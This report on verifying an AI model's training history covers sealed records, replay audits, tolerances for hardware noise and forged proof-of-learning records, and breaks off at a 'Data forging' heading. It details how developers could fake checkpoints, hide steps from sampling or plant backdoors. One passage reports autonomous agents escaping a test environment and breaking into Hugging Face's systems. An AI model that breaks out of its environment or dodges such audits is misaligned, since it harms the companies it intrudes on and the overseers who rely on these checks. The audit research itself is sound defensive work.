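# Verifying a Model's Training History from Developer Records and from Weights Alone

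## Records and weights as evidence of training

The training history of an AI model is the sequence of data, code, settings and computation that produced it. Developers make claims about this history, including which data they used or excluded, how much computing power a run took, and what safety training the model received. A regulator, a customer or another government may want to check such a claim before relying on it. This report calls whoever checks the claim the verifier.

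Cooperative verification tests the developer's own training records, which may be false, using whatever access the developer grants. Forensic reconstruction examines a finished model to infer how it was trained, without help from its supplier. The traces that training leaves in the model may be faint or ambiguous, and the supplier may have tampered with them.

A model's training history matters even when its behaviour can be tested. If a model helps with a dangerous request, someone may have removed its safeguards by further training, or the safeguards may never have worked. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give this as an example of a question that tests of a public AI product leave unanswered. They add that a dishonest developer might recognise the tests and rig the answers.

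### What happens in training

A neural network passes data through layers of simple connected units. Its weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection, and a large model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the data. A language model's loss on a text is low when the model gave high probability to each token (a word or fragment of a word) that came next.

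The adjustment happens in gradient steps. The training program takes a small batch of data, works out in which direction each weight would have to move to lower the loss on that batch, and moves all of them slightly:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \nabla L(w_t; B_t)$$

Here $w_t$ denotes the weights after step $t$, $B_t$ the batch, $L$ the loss and $\eta$ the step size, or learning rate. Most practical optimizers also use running averages from earlier steps, so the weights and the batch alone do not determine the next step.

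Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), it exposes a model to billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is called a base model, as is any other model from which someone derives a new one. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as conversations in which an assistant declines dangerous requests. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a person or program scores them, and the updates make high-scoring outputs more likely. Much of the data is therefore created during the run, so the developer cannot list it beforehand.

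Developers of large models routinely save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at particular points in training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, trained a version of GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Each batch held 491,520 tokens, so the model trained on about 490 million tokens between checkpoints. Resuming such a run exactly requires the optimizer's running averages, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data, as well as the weights.

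### What a verifier may hold

The evidence can be nearly everything or almost nothing. From most to least:

1. *The full training transcript*, meaning the ordered data, the code, the settings and the checkpoints. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that a verifier with the whole transcript can check practically every property of a run by re-running parts of it.
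2. *Commitments with selected openings.* A commitment is a cryptographic fingerprint of data or weights, published early. If the developer later alters the data, the fingerprint no longer matches. The verifier picks some items, and the developer reveals only those. Choi and colleagues suggest that the verifier might receive nothing but fingerprints, while the data and weights themselves appear only on a secure cluster that both sides trust.
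3. *The final weights and the base model.* The verifier can subtract one set of weights from the other and see where the later training moved them, and how far. The data that moved them is missing.
4. *The final weights alone.* The verifier can run the model, inspect its internal activity and compute its loss on any text.
5. *Query access alone.* The verifier sends inputs and reads outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes this "black-box" access as the weakest form of access to a trained model, and as the least that an audit should have.

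The same paper suggests thinking of stronger access as bringing an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. But the kind of access also matters. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes white-box access, to weights and internal activity, from "outside-the-box" access, to training data, code and documentation. An auditor can have all of a model's weights without having any of its training data.

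*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measured how far effort can make up for missing access in three audit tasks, using small networks trained to act as the auditor. More queries and a larger auditing network helped more than deeper access in estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups. Access to the inner layers was decisive in catching a developer who passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another. None of the tasks concerned training history, so these trade-offs do not carry over directly. Even unlimited queries seem unlikely to replace a record of data order that nobody kept.

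### Cooperation without honesty

A developer that cooperates by giving access may still lie. Choi and colleagues assume a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography for a party that will cheat only if it expects a high probability of escaping detection. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, makes the same assumption about companies and governments that might break rules on large training runs. This makes the verifier's job easier, because the verifier only has to make lying too risky, not impossible. The assumption fails for a developer that has little to lose from exposure.

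Existing audits mostly rest on more trust than that. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. At the lowest level, an audit takes weeks, and the auditors largely accept the company's statements and cannot detect an undisclosed training run. Brundage and colleagues considered only this level achievable in January 2026. The second level adds months of work and samples of training logs, but still assumes that nobody is actively deceiving the auditors. The third level is the first to include cryptographic evidence of how training went, along with an accounting of computing power that could expose large undisclosed runs.

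Outside investigators may get only limited access. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the two sides agreed on seven questions in advance, that the investigators could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. The investigation concerned an incident rather than training, but a developer could set similar terms for access to training records.

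A developer may also refuse to cooperate. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier could presume a violation from the refusal, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could make refusal itself a breach. This works only against a party with a duty to cooperate, and does little against a supplier, the party that hands over only the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution. The last person in such a chain may have trained nothing and may not know the model's history. A verifier then has no records to request and must rely on forensic reconstruction.

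### Why weights underdetermine history

Different training histories can produce the same weights. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (Wynne, 2025) demonstrates this with a straight line fitted by least squares. Fitting any two of the points (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) gives $f(x) = x$. Fitting (0,−1), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,2) gives the same line, even though none of these points lies on it, because the errors cancel. Someone who has only the line's intercept of 0 and slope of 1 cannot tell which of these datasets produced it.

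Wynne explains that the fit depends on the data only through a summary, which statisticians call a sufficient statistic. For a least-squares line, the number of points and the sums of $x$, $y$, $x^2$ and $xy$ are enough. Nobody can recover from the line what the summary drops, but the line still rules out some datasets. The points (0,0) and (1,2) would have given $f(x) = 2x$, so a verifier who sees $f(x) = x$ can reject the claim that those two points were the whole dataset. Wynne also stresses that partial recovery can be informative, as when an attacker learns that a classifier's training images showed cats and dogs but recovers none of the pictures. A network with billions of weights can retain far more about its data than a line's two coefficients can, so the example shows that the ambiguity exists but gives little indication of how large it is for a language model.

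Checkpoints remove some of the ambiguity. Suppose the even simpler model $f(x) = bx$ starts at $b = 0$ and is trained by gradient steps on the average squared error, with learning rate $\eta$. Dataset A contains the points (0,0) and (1,1), and dataset B contains (0,0) and (2,2). Each step on A multiplies the distance between $b$ and 1 by $1 - \eta$, and each step on B multiplies it by $1 - 4\eta$.

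| Data | Step size $\eta$ | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.271 | 1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.784 | 1 |
| A | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.784 | 1 |

With a step size of 0.1, both datasets lead to the same final weight through different intermediate weights, so one early checkpoint is enough to tell them apart. But training on dataset A with a step size of 0.4 reproduces B's checkpoints exactly. Intermediate records can therefore help identify the training history, but more than one history may still fit them.

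### Faithfulness, uniqueness and completeness

Choi and colleagues define the problem formally. A developer trains on data $D^*$, obtains weights $W^*$, and gives the verifier a transcript that names a dataset $D$, which may not be $D^*$. A valid protocol accepts an honest transcript with probability at least $1 - \delta_1$ and rejects, with probability at least $1 - \delta_2$, any false transcript that a developer could feasibly compute. Both $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ must be far below one half. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their own tools fall short of this standard because they are heuristics without a proof, but they identify two conditions that a protocol has to meet.

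Faithfulness means that the recorded checkpoints came from the recorded training. Suppose a developer reports dataset A, a step size of 0.1 and the checkpoints 0, 0.5 and 1. One step from 0 leads to 0.1, so the reported training could not have produced the 0.5. Replay tests faithfulness directly by re-running a stretch of training from one checkpoint to see whether it leads to the next.

Uniqueness means that nobody can feasibly find a second, false transcript that leads to the same weights. A developer that trained on B with a step size of 0.1 could report A with a step size of 0.4. Every step of that report would match on replay, so it would pass even a perfect test of faithfulness while naming the wrong data. The remedy is to set limits on acceptable runs before training starts, for instance by fixing the step size. In real networks the developer has many more choices to exploit, including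 the starting weights and the order of the data.

Completeness means that the records cover all the training that affected the model. Suppose the developer trained on B, deleted the first step, and reported 0.4 as a random starting value. The records are faithful from that point on, but they omit the first step. Training after the last recorded checkpoint leaves the same kind of gap. Baker and colleagues build their framework around this division, requiring a verifier to check that declared computing work was what the developer said it was and, separately, that no undeclared work took place.

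Nuclear inspectors have faced the same division for decades and call its two sides correctness and completeness. According to a U.S. Department of Energy timeline, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uncovered Iraq's covert weapons programme in 1991, and in 1995 its board reaffirmed that safeguards should verify both properties of a state's declarations. Inspectors cannot deal with completeness effectively without a high level of cooperation from the state, according to an article published by the IAEA. For AI, Shavit proposes showing completeness indirectly, by accounting for what the chips did to show that no capacity was left over for a forbidden run. This approach covers large runs on specialised chips but not fine-tuning on a handful of consumer machines.

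### A hypothetical chat model

A developer releasing a chat model might claim that it trained the model on dataset D, that it left out a corpus of texts on dangerous pathogens, and that the last stage of training was safety fine-tuning, which taught the model to decline harmful requests.

Statements like these resemble what developers publish, though real ones are often thinner. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight language models from 2025 and found that six mentioned curating data for safety, two of them in no more than three sentences. None mentioned any technique for establishing provenance. (Silence in a report does not show that a developer did nothing, as they note.)

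The statement about the biology corpus matters because a model that declines a question may never have learned the material, or may have learned it and then learned to refuse. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning are enough to undo even the best defences added after pretraining, whereas filtering whole scientific fields out of the pretraining data seems to give more durable protection. However, filtering was ineffective in one test on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

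These statements need different evidence. "Trained on D" means that something happened, which a faithful record or a trace in the weights could support. "Trained only on D" would be a much stronger claim. The claim that the corpus was excluded covers every run that fed into the model, so it needs complete evidence. A faithful record of training on D doesn't rule out an earlier, unrecorded run on the corpus. "Safety fine-tuning came last" means both that it came after the other training and that no training followed it, so even a short unrecorded run afterward would make it false.

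Suppose the verifier gets the same model from a supplier that offers no records. The three statements still mean the same thing, but the verifier can test them only against the weights, perhaps with a base model for comparison. The supplier may also have changed the weights since the developer released them.

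## Sealing and replaying training records

A verifier with a full training transcript could rerun all of the training and check whether it produces the model's weights. Choi and colleagues rule this out as a routine check because a government would need as much computing power for audits as all AI developers combined use for training. Replay takes less computing power because the verifier reruns only some segments of the training. It works only if the developer cannot predict which segments will be rerun and cannot change the record after finding out.

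### The procedure

*REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the procedure for a client who pays an outside company to fine-tune a language model and wants to check the work. Here the company is the developer, and the client or someone the client appoints is the verifier. The training uses LoRA, which freezes the base model and trains a small set of added weights.

Before training starts, the two sides publish fingerprints of the base model, the settings and the dataset. For the dataset they build a Merkle tree by fingerprinting every example, then each pair of fingerprints, and so on until only one fingerprint, the root, is left. Changing any example would change the root, and the developer can later prove that an example belongs to the dataset by revealing only that example and a few fingerprints. The two sides also fix the rule for choosing which steps to check, and the developer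 stores the starting state.

Choi and colleagues also propose computing the random seed from the fingerprints of the data. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples, so altering one bit of one example would completely change that order. If the data arrives in portions, the developer can compute a new seed for each portion before training on it. Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not cover reinforcement learning, where the data does not exist in advance.

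During training, the developer writes a short record of every step and fingerprints the record. Each record contains fingerprints of the state before and after the step, the position of the batch in the data, the learning rate, the reported loss and the size of the weight update. It also links to the previous record's fingerprint, so nobody can change an old record without changing all the later ones. The developer also saves a checkpoint every few steps.

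After the last step, the developer seals the record by giving the verifier the final fingerprint in the chain, a Merkle root of all the step records, and a fingerprint of the final weights. The verifier acknowledges the seal and only then draws the random numbers that determine which steps to check, because a developer who knew the choice earlier could carry out those steps honestly and cheat on the rest. The design takes the numbers from a public beacon, which publishes unpredictable values on a schedule, and combines them with the seal.

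The developer must get only one attempt at sealing the records. Suppose an audit would catch a fraud 95% of the time. A developer who could prepare 20 different seals and see the challenge each would produce would have a 64% chance of finding at least one that lets the fraud through.

For each chosen step, the developer reveals the last checkpoint before it and the batches that followed. The verifier compares these with the sealed fingerprints, restores the checkpoint and reruns the training up to the chosen step. With a checkpoint every five steps, checking step 34 means restoring the state after step 30 and replaying steps 31 to 34. The verifier rejects the record if a recomputed value differs from the sealed one, or if the developer fails to provide something needed for the replay.

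Xia and colleagues tested a prototype on a 100-step fine-tuning run of Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with about 7 billion weights. They planted a false loss report at step 19, a false report of the update size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. The random draw picked ten steps, including 35 and 51. The verifier accepted the first seven and stopped at step 35, where the recorded update size was zero and the replayed size was about 0.085. Separate checks aimed at steps 19 and 51 caught the other two faults.

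Training took 363 seconds, and the audit took 145 even though it stopped early. By then the verifier had replayed 34 steps, some more than once because it handled each target separately. The prototype also left out two safeguards in the design. It drew random numbers locally instead of from a beacon, and it checked batch fingerprints without checking that the batches belonged to a committed dataset.

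### Full checkpoints and valid fingerprints

Any exact restart needs the weights, the optimizer's running averages, the random-number state and the data position. Xia and colleagues also store the optimizer's step counters and the state of the learning-rate schedule. Leaving one of these out can change later training steps, even though the weights look right.

A simple optimizer might keep a running sum $v$. At each step it replaces $v$ with $0.9v + g$, where $g$ is the gradient, and then changes the weight by $-0.1v$. If two checkpoints contain the same weight but $v$ is 0 in one and −5 in the other, a next gradient of −1 moves the weight by 0.1 in the first case and by 0.55 in the second. A developer could exploit this by reporting the true weights with false running averages. Xia and colleagues built such a record by altering the averages in an honest one and resealing it, and the replay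 exposed the change.

Saving so much so often is practical here because LoRA trains few weights. A checkpoint for the 7-billion-weight model takes about 61 megabytes. If the developer trained all 7 billion weights, a checkpoint containing each weight and its two running averages, at four bytes a number, would take 84 gigabytes. Developers therefore save checkpoints much less often in large runs, and the verifier has to replay longer stretches of training.

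A valid fingerprint rules out changes after sealing, but the developer may have made the data up beforehand. In the test on Qwen2.5-7B, the record of step 35 had a valid fingerprint but a false update size. A checkpoint's fingerprint is equally valid whether the developer got the weights from the declared training, from other training or by copying another model. Only recomputing the step shows whether the declared training leads from one sealed state to the next.

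### Hardware noise and tolerances

Even an honest replay may not reproduce the recorded weights exactly. Computers round the result of nearly every arithmetic operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change their sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right gives 100 after each step, because the machine rounds 100.4 down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds up to 101.

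Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, explain why this happens between types of GPU, the chips that do most AI training. A GPU splits each large sum among thousands of parallel threads. GPUs with different numbers of computing units split the work differently, and differences in memory speed change the order partial results arrive in. Adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding, and over many training steps these tiny differences can grow into visibly different models. In their experiments, fixing the software version, the random seed and the available deterministic settings did not remove the differences between three GPU types.

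One solution is to accept a replay that comes close enough. Let $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ be two consecutive recorded checkpoints, and let $\hat{W}_i$ be the weights that the verifier gets by replaying the training between them. Choi and colleagues measure the reproduction error as

$$e_i = \frac{\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_i \rVert_2}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_{i-1} \rVert_2 + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert_2\right)}$$

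The double bars stand for straight-line distance in weight space. The numerator is the distance between the replayed and the recorded result. The denominator is the average distance that the weights moved in the two versions, so the error does not depend on the segment's length. The error is 0 for a perfect match and at most 2. A segment counts as reproducible if the error stays below a tolerance $\epsilon$ with probability greater than $1 - \delta$ over the hardware noise.

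In the one-weight model $f(x) = bx$, training on the points (0,0) and (1,1) with a step size of 0.1 moves $b$ from 0.1 to 0.19. If noise makes the replay end at 0.1901, the error is 0.0001 divided by 0.09005, or about 0.001. If the developer secretly used the points (0,0) and (2,2) instead, the recorded weight would be 0.46 but the replay would still give 0.19, so the error would be 0.27 divided by 0.225, or 1.2.

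Real cheating can be much subtler, so the tolerance has to be just above the normal variation between honest training runs. Choi and colleagues estimate that variation by training on the reported data several times and measuring how much the results differ. In their GPT-2 experiments, they secretly added data to one of the 18 segments, either 50% more of the same kind of text or 5% of computer code. Replaying the segment distinguished both cases from honest training.

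Changes smaller than the noise go undetected. Choi and colleagues say that their method misses small additions of data and small direct changes to the weights, either of which could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. They also suggest that a developer might temporarily use a lower learning rate than it reports, to shrink the trace of undeclared training. A tighter tolerance leaves less room for this but wrongly rejects more records from honest developers.

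### Exact replay

The alternative is to remove the noise so that the verifier can require every bit to match. Srivastava and colleagues had the developer and the verifier compute at higher precision than the model needs and round after each intermediate calculation. This removes most differences, but not those where the two results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. If both parties round to whole numbers, for example, 2.4999 becomes 2 and 2.5001 becomes 3. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the verifier rounds the same way.

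But the verifier must not copy every choice. If the developer gets 3.0001 and rounds down to 3, a verifier who gets 2.9999 and also rounds down would end up with 2. So the developer logs its choice only for results near a boundary. Srivastava and colleagues used this method to get identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU for ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and for a GPT-2 model with 117 million.

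Exact matching also makes disputes easier to settle. In the scheme of Srivastava and colleagues, an auditor whom the client trusts retrains the entire model, and the trainer and auditor each store fingerprints of their checkpoints in a Merkle tree. Every checkpoint matches if the roots of the two trees do. If the roots differ, the parties compare fingerprints down one branch until they find the first checkpoint where their records differ. With 1,024 checkpoints this takes ten comparisons, and a judge then reruns only one interval to see who is wrong. The approach is called optimistic verification because the client accepts the result by default and requests the full check only if suspicious.

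In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) propose a scheme in which several trainers run the same job and a referee settles any disagreement. They describe it as a middle ground between full proofs, which take a lot of computation, and approximate checks, which are insecure. At least one trainer must be honest, and Arun and colleagues warn that trainers who rent the same data centre could all suffer from the same fault. The scheme relies on RepOps, a software library that makes different machines produce identical results.

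*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) used RepOps to pretrain a language model with 1.6 billion weights. The paper distinguishes determinism, where one machine repeats its own result, from reproducibility, where different kinds of machine produce results identical in every bit. The deterministic mode in most training software provides only determinism. RepOps performs every sum in the same order on all hardware, which makes it somewhat slower, and computes each random number directly from the seed and its position in a sequence. Apple's GPUs turn numbers extremely close to zero into zero, so RepOps makes every other machine do the same.

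The data order needs similar care, because ordinary software distributes batches differently when the number of GPUs changes. Donaghy and colleagues defined a single order that depends only on the seed and the list of data files. They published the dataset, the code and a checkpoint every 100 steps, so anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer.

Donaghy and colleagues overstate their case when they write that the single fingerprint produced by the whole run definitively proves that the model was trained as declared, since the fingerprint by itself could come from an invented record. They propose that many independent auditors each certify some of the steps until they have covered the entire run, so the strength of the proof would depend on how much of the run the auditors had certified.

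*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the work on the verifier. It reproduces the matrix multiplications of particular NVIDIA GPUs bit for bit on a CPU. If the same could be done for a whole training run, a verifier could check the developer's record on different hardware without the developer having to train with special software.

Xia and colleagues chose the simplest option, in which the verifier uses the same type of GPU and the same software as the developer. They replayed 2,100 steps (900 each on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 300 on Qwen2.5-14B), and all of them matched the original training bit for bit. Accuracy on the first two models stayed within 0.011 percentage points of ordinary training. Qwen2.5-7B took 13% to 50% longer to train, with the largest slowdown on the longest texts. Almost all of the slowdown came from the deterministic calculations, since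 taking the fingerprints and saving the checkpoints added less than 1%. It affects every training step, however few the verifier later checks.

### How many steps to check

Suppose a sealed record has $N$ steps, of which $k$ would fail a replay, and the verifier picks $s$ of them at random. The first pick misses all the bad steps with probability $(N-k)/N$. If it does, $N-1$ steps are left, of which $N-1-k$ are good, so the second pick misses with probability $(N-1-k)/(N-1)$. Multiplying these factors gives the chance that every pick misses, and the chance of catching the developer is the remainder:

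$$P = 1 - \prod_{j=0}^{s-1} \frac{N-k-j}{N-j}$$

Xia and colleagues work this out for 200 steps with 10 sampled. They also calculate the penalty needed to deter a developer who cares only about the average payoff. If cheating brings a gain $G$ when it succeeds and a penalty $\Lambda$ when it fails, and it fails with probability $P$, then its average payoff is negative once $P\Lambda$ exceeds $(1-P)G$.

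| Bad steps among 200 | Chance of detection with 10 sampled | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 19 |
| 5 | 22.8% | 3.4 |
| 10 | 40.9% | 1.45 |

A low chance of detection may therefore be enough if the penalty is large and someone can enforce it.

In a long run the picks are nearly independent, so if a fraction $f$ of the steps is bad, the chance of detection with $s$ samples is close to $1 - (1-f)^s$. With 1% of the steps altered, 95% detection requires $0.99^s \le 0.05$, which gives $s = 299$. About 300 samples are therefore enough whether the run has 100,000 steps or 10 million.

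Sampling is much less effective when faults are rare. If only one step is bad, the formula reduces to $s/N$, and the verifier has to sample 95% of the run for the same assurance. That step can be easy to miss even if it affects everything after it. Suppose a developer alters the weights at step 500 and then trains honestly. Each later step follows correctly from the altered weights and passes its replay, so only step 500 fails. For a given sample size, the chance of detection depends on how many steps the developer faked, regardless of how much those steps changed the model.

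Replaying from checkpoints makes the verifier more likely to catch a bad step, because it also checks the steps on the way to its target. For one set of five bad steps among 200, with a checkpoint every five steps, Xia and colleagues calculate that ten random targets would include a bad step 22.8% of the time, but replaying up to those targets would cover one 55% of the time. Checking the additional steps takes more computation. In a run of a million steps with a checkpoint every 1,000, reaching a random target takes about 500 steps of replay, so 300 targets would take roughly 150,000 steps, or 15% of the original run.

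### Using the record to choose the steps

A verifier may do better by first checking steps that seem unusual than by choosing steps at random. Choi and colleagues replay segments where the weights moved unusually far. They also replay some random segments, because a developer that cheated in every segment would leave no outlier. Xia and colleagues rank steps by how far the change in loss and the size of the update depart from typical values. They draw about 80% of the sample from the top 15% of the ranking and the rest from the remaining steps.

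In three 200-step runs on Qwen2.5-7B, the learning rate was quadrupled at five steps. Three of those five steps ranked in the top 15% in every run, which raised the chance of directly hitting one with ten samples from 22.8% to 64%. When five updates were skipped instead, the top 15% contained none of the skipped steps in two runs and one in the third. In the two runs with none, the chance fell to about 5%.

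They then measured how this affects the time an audit takes, using a model with 1.5 billion weights trained for 100 steps. For each kind of fault, they found the smallest sample with at least a 90% chance of a direct hit and timed audits of that size on one honest run.

| Fault used to set the sample size | Random sample | Guided sample | Audit time, random | Audit time, guided | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
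| Learning rate ×4 at 5 steps | 37 | 12 | 265 s | 135 s | −49% |
| Learning rate ×4 at 10 steps | 20 | 6 | 189 s | 63 s | −67% |
| 5 skipped updates | 37 | 46 | 265 s | 365 s | +38% |

The time falls less than the sample size does, because the replays overlap and some targets require a second interval. These savings are also a best case, since Xia and colleagues had to set the sample sizes using the locations of the faults, which a real verifier would not know. A separate 100-step training run of a 1.5-billion-weight model took only 88 seconds, probably on another type of GPU. At this scale, rerunning everything in order might have been quicker than most of these audits, so sampling makes sense mainly for much longer runs.

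The developer also supplies the values used to rank steps for guided sampling, and can falsify them. When Xia and colleagues replaced the reported values at the bad steps with ordinary-looking ones, the ranking missed every bad step, and guided sampling needed 92 steps, compared with 74 for random sampling. A verifier that happens to replay those steps can still reject the record because the values are false. Random sampling is safer against a developer that knows the ranking rule, while guided sampling seems better suited to catching careless shortcuts.

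### Comparing gradients instead of weights

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, return to tolerances but apply them to gradients, the directions in which a batch of data pushes each weight. They argue that operations such as scaling and clipping can hide a deviation before it reaches the weights. A single distance can also hide a large change to only a few weights.

The verifier replays an interval from its sealed start. It then computes the gradient on the same batch twice, once at the weights it reached and once at the weights the developer recorded. It takes the difference between the two gradients for each weight and checks the distribution of these differences, from the 1st percentile to the largest. Every percentile must stay below a limit set from honest replays on different GPUs. Su and colleagues calibrated their limits on ten GPU types and multiplied them by three as a safety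 margin.

A committee checks the sampled intervals, and the developer loses a deposit if a majority of members reject any of them. The scheme assumes that most committee members are honest, that whoever calibrated the limits did so honestly, and that the developer responds to financial incentives.

None of the attacks that Su and colleagues tried succeeded. They dropped parts of batches, reused old updates, trained at lower precision and tampered with the data. They also designed an attack that stayed within the limits while trying to change particular predictions. This last attack is the most important test of a tolerance, since small permitted errors could add up to a meaningful change, which is why Xia and colleagues demand exact matches. Other attacks might still work, and Su and colleagues exclude attacks on the optimizer's state.

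In their approach, keeping evidence every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduced storage by a factor of 1,996, but each sampled interval then requires 2,000 steps of replay. The whole system used 14.3% more computation than unverified training, not counting the calibration. It also works across different GPUs, unlike the prototype of Xia and colleagues.

Unlike exact replay, replay within set limits can falsely reject an honest developer's work. When Su and colleagues reused limits from one setup in another, they falsely rejected 0.055% of intervals on average and 1.1% in the worst case. If errors occur independently, an honest developer facing ten checks has about a 0.5% chance of failing at least one at the average rate and a 10% chance at the worst. With the 300 checks from the earlier calculation, the chances rise to 15% and 96%. An audit that large would need much looser limits, or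 a rule that a failed interval gets another replay before anyone loses a deposit.

### What a passed replay establishes

A successful replay shows that the declared calculation, applied to the committed data, leads from one sealed state to the next, exactly or within the tolerance. For the steps nobody replayed, the verifier has only the probability that the sampling formula gives. Xia and colleagues add that a successful replay does not show how much computing power the developer used or how good the final model is.

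It also does not rule out unrecorded training before the first sealed state, such as an earlier run on the pathogen texts in the chat-model example. The end of the record is easier to secure because the seal includes a fingerprint of the final weights. The verifier can use this fingerprint to check that the released file contains those weights and that no later training changed them.

A replay also cannot show that the data was harmless. Xia and colleagues simulated 1,260 audit configurations and included a case where the developer openly commits to a dataset that contains harmful examples and trains on it exactly as declared. The simulated audits detected this 0% of the time because the simulation counts a step as bad only if it departs from the declared training.

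A verifier who cares about the content has to examine the data separately. Replay makes that examination more useful because it ties the data to the model. Obvious material, such as a folder of pathogen research, should be easy to find in an opened dataset. Poisoned examples are harder to find because each may look ordinary among millions of others, and Donaghy and colleagues note that a few can be enough to plant a backdoor. Replay would not expose them, since an exact replay of the steps that used them would match in every bit.

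## False training records

Replay can confirm that the declared data leads from each checkpoint to the next, but other data might produce the same checkpoints, as datasets A and B did in the one-weight example. Whether a developer could use this to forge the training record of a large neural network depends on the resources it will put into the forgery and how much of the run it was free to choose.

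### A test for model thieves

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed replaying checkpoints to settle disputes over who owns a model. A thief who copies the finished weights has none of the earlier checkpoints and can't guess them because training is noisy. The real owner can produce the checkpoints and the batches between them, and an arbitrator can replay some of the steps. *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), by the same researchers, argues that trainers own a model because they spent computing power on it, just as buyers own a car because they spent money on it.

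Jia and colleagues consider only forgeries that take less computation than the original training, because a thief who needed more might as well train a model honestly. They also assume that the thief knows the final weights, the architecture and the training data, but not the random choices made during the run, such as the starting weights and the order of the batches.

If a training run cost $100 million, a forged record costing $150 million would be useless to a thief but might be worth it to a developer that is hiding forbidden training data and would otherwise lose permission to sell the model. The developer also has the true checkpoints, seeds and batch order, and can plan the forgery before training begins. Choi and colleagues therefore want a protocol to withstand every computationally feasible forgery, even one that costs far more than the training did.

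### Convenient starts and tiny steps

The crudest forgery is to claim that training started at the final weights, so there are no training steps to account for. A verifier would notice that such weights do not look random. But Choi and colleagues warn that statistical tests of randomness are loose enough for a forger to choose starting weights that pass them and are still close to the final weights. For example, a test that checks only the overall spread of the values would miss a forgery in which ordinary random values were drawn and each was then assigned to the weight where it was most useful. It is safer for the verifier to recompute the starting weights from a seed that the developer could not freely choose.

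The forger also needs checkpoints between the start and the end. Fang, Jia and colleagues (*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, 2022) placed them closer together than the verifier's tolerance and listed a near-zero learning rate in the forged record. Replaying training from any of these checkpoints barely changes the weights, whatever the data, so the result is close enough to the next checkpoint to pass. Forged records for two image classifiers passed even when the verifier checked every update, and making them took almost no computation.

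A relative tolerance would catch this attack. Suppose a recorded step moves the weights by 0.001, while the replay does not move them at all. The step passes under a fixed tolerance of 0.008. The error measure of Choi and colleagues divides the difference of 0.001 by the average of the recorded and replayed movements, 0.0005, and gives 2, the highest possible error. Fang and colleagues tried a similar rule, which requires the difference to be smaller than both the recorded and the replayed movement. It stopped all the attacks they knew of. Limits on the learning rate would also stop this attack if they were agreed before training.

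Forgers can also exploit a predictable choice of which training steps to check. Jia and colleagues had the verifier replay the largest updates in each epoch (one pass through the training data), because forged records tended to contain unusually large ones. Fang and colleagues got around this by putting five large, genuine updates into each epoch and faking the rest, so a verifier who checked the five largest found nothing wrong. Drawing steps at random after the developer has sealed the record makes this trick much less useful.

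### Invented and reordered data

A forger who knows the current weights could invent examples, or rearrange real ones, so that the next update moves the weights in a chosen direction. Fang and colleagues tested whether a forger could use this method to get from a new random start to the weights of a stolen model. They tried a step on each training example separately, and none brought the weights closer to the target, either at the start or after 200 epochs. Inventing data did not work well either, because lowering the training loss tended to conflict with approaching the target. Each image in their data has 3,072 numbers, while an update to the smaller of their two networks has 270,000, so a single image can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible updates.

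A fresh run is also unlikely to reach the same weights by chance. Fang and colleagues trained the smaller network repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random choices. The resulting models were 71.5 apart in weight space on average, farther than any of them was from zero (about 55.5).

These results are encouraging, but they concern a thief who has to find a new sequence of checkpoints leading to the final weights. A dishonest developer already has the true checkpoints, so it can keep them all and try to replace only the data.

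### Data forging

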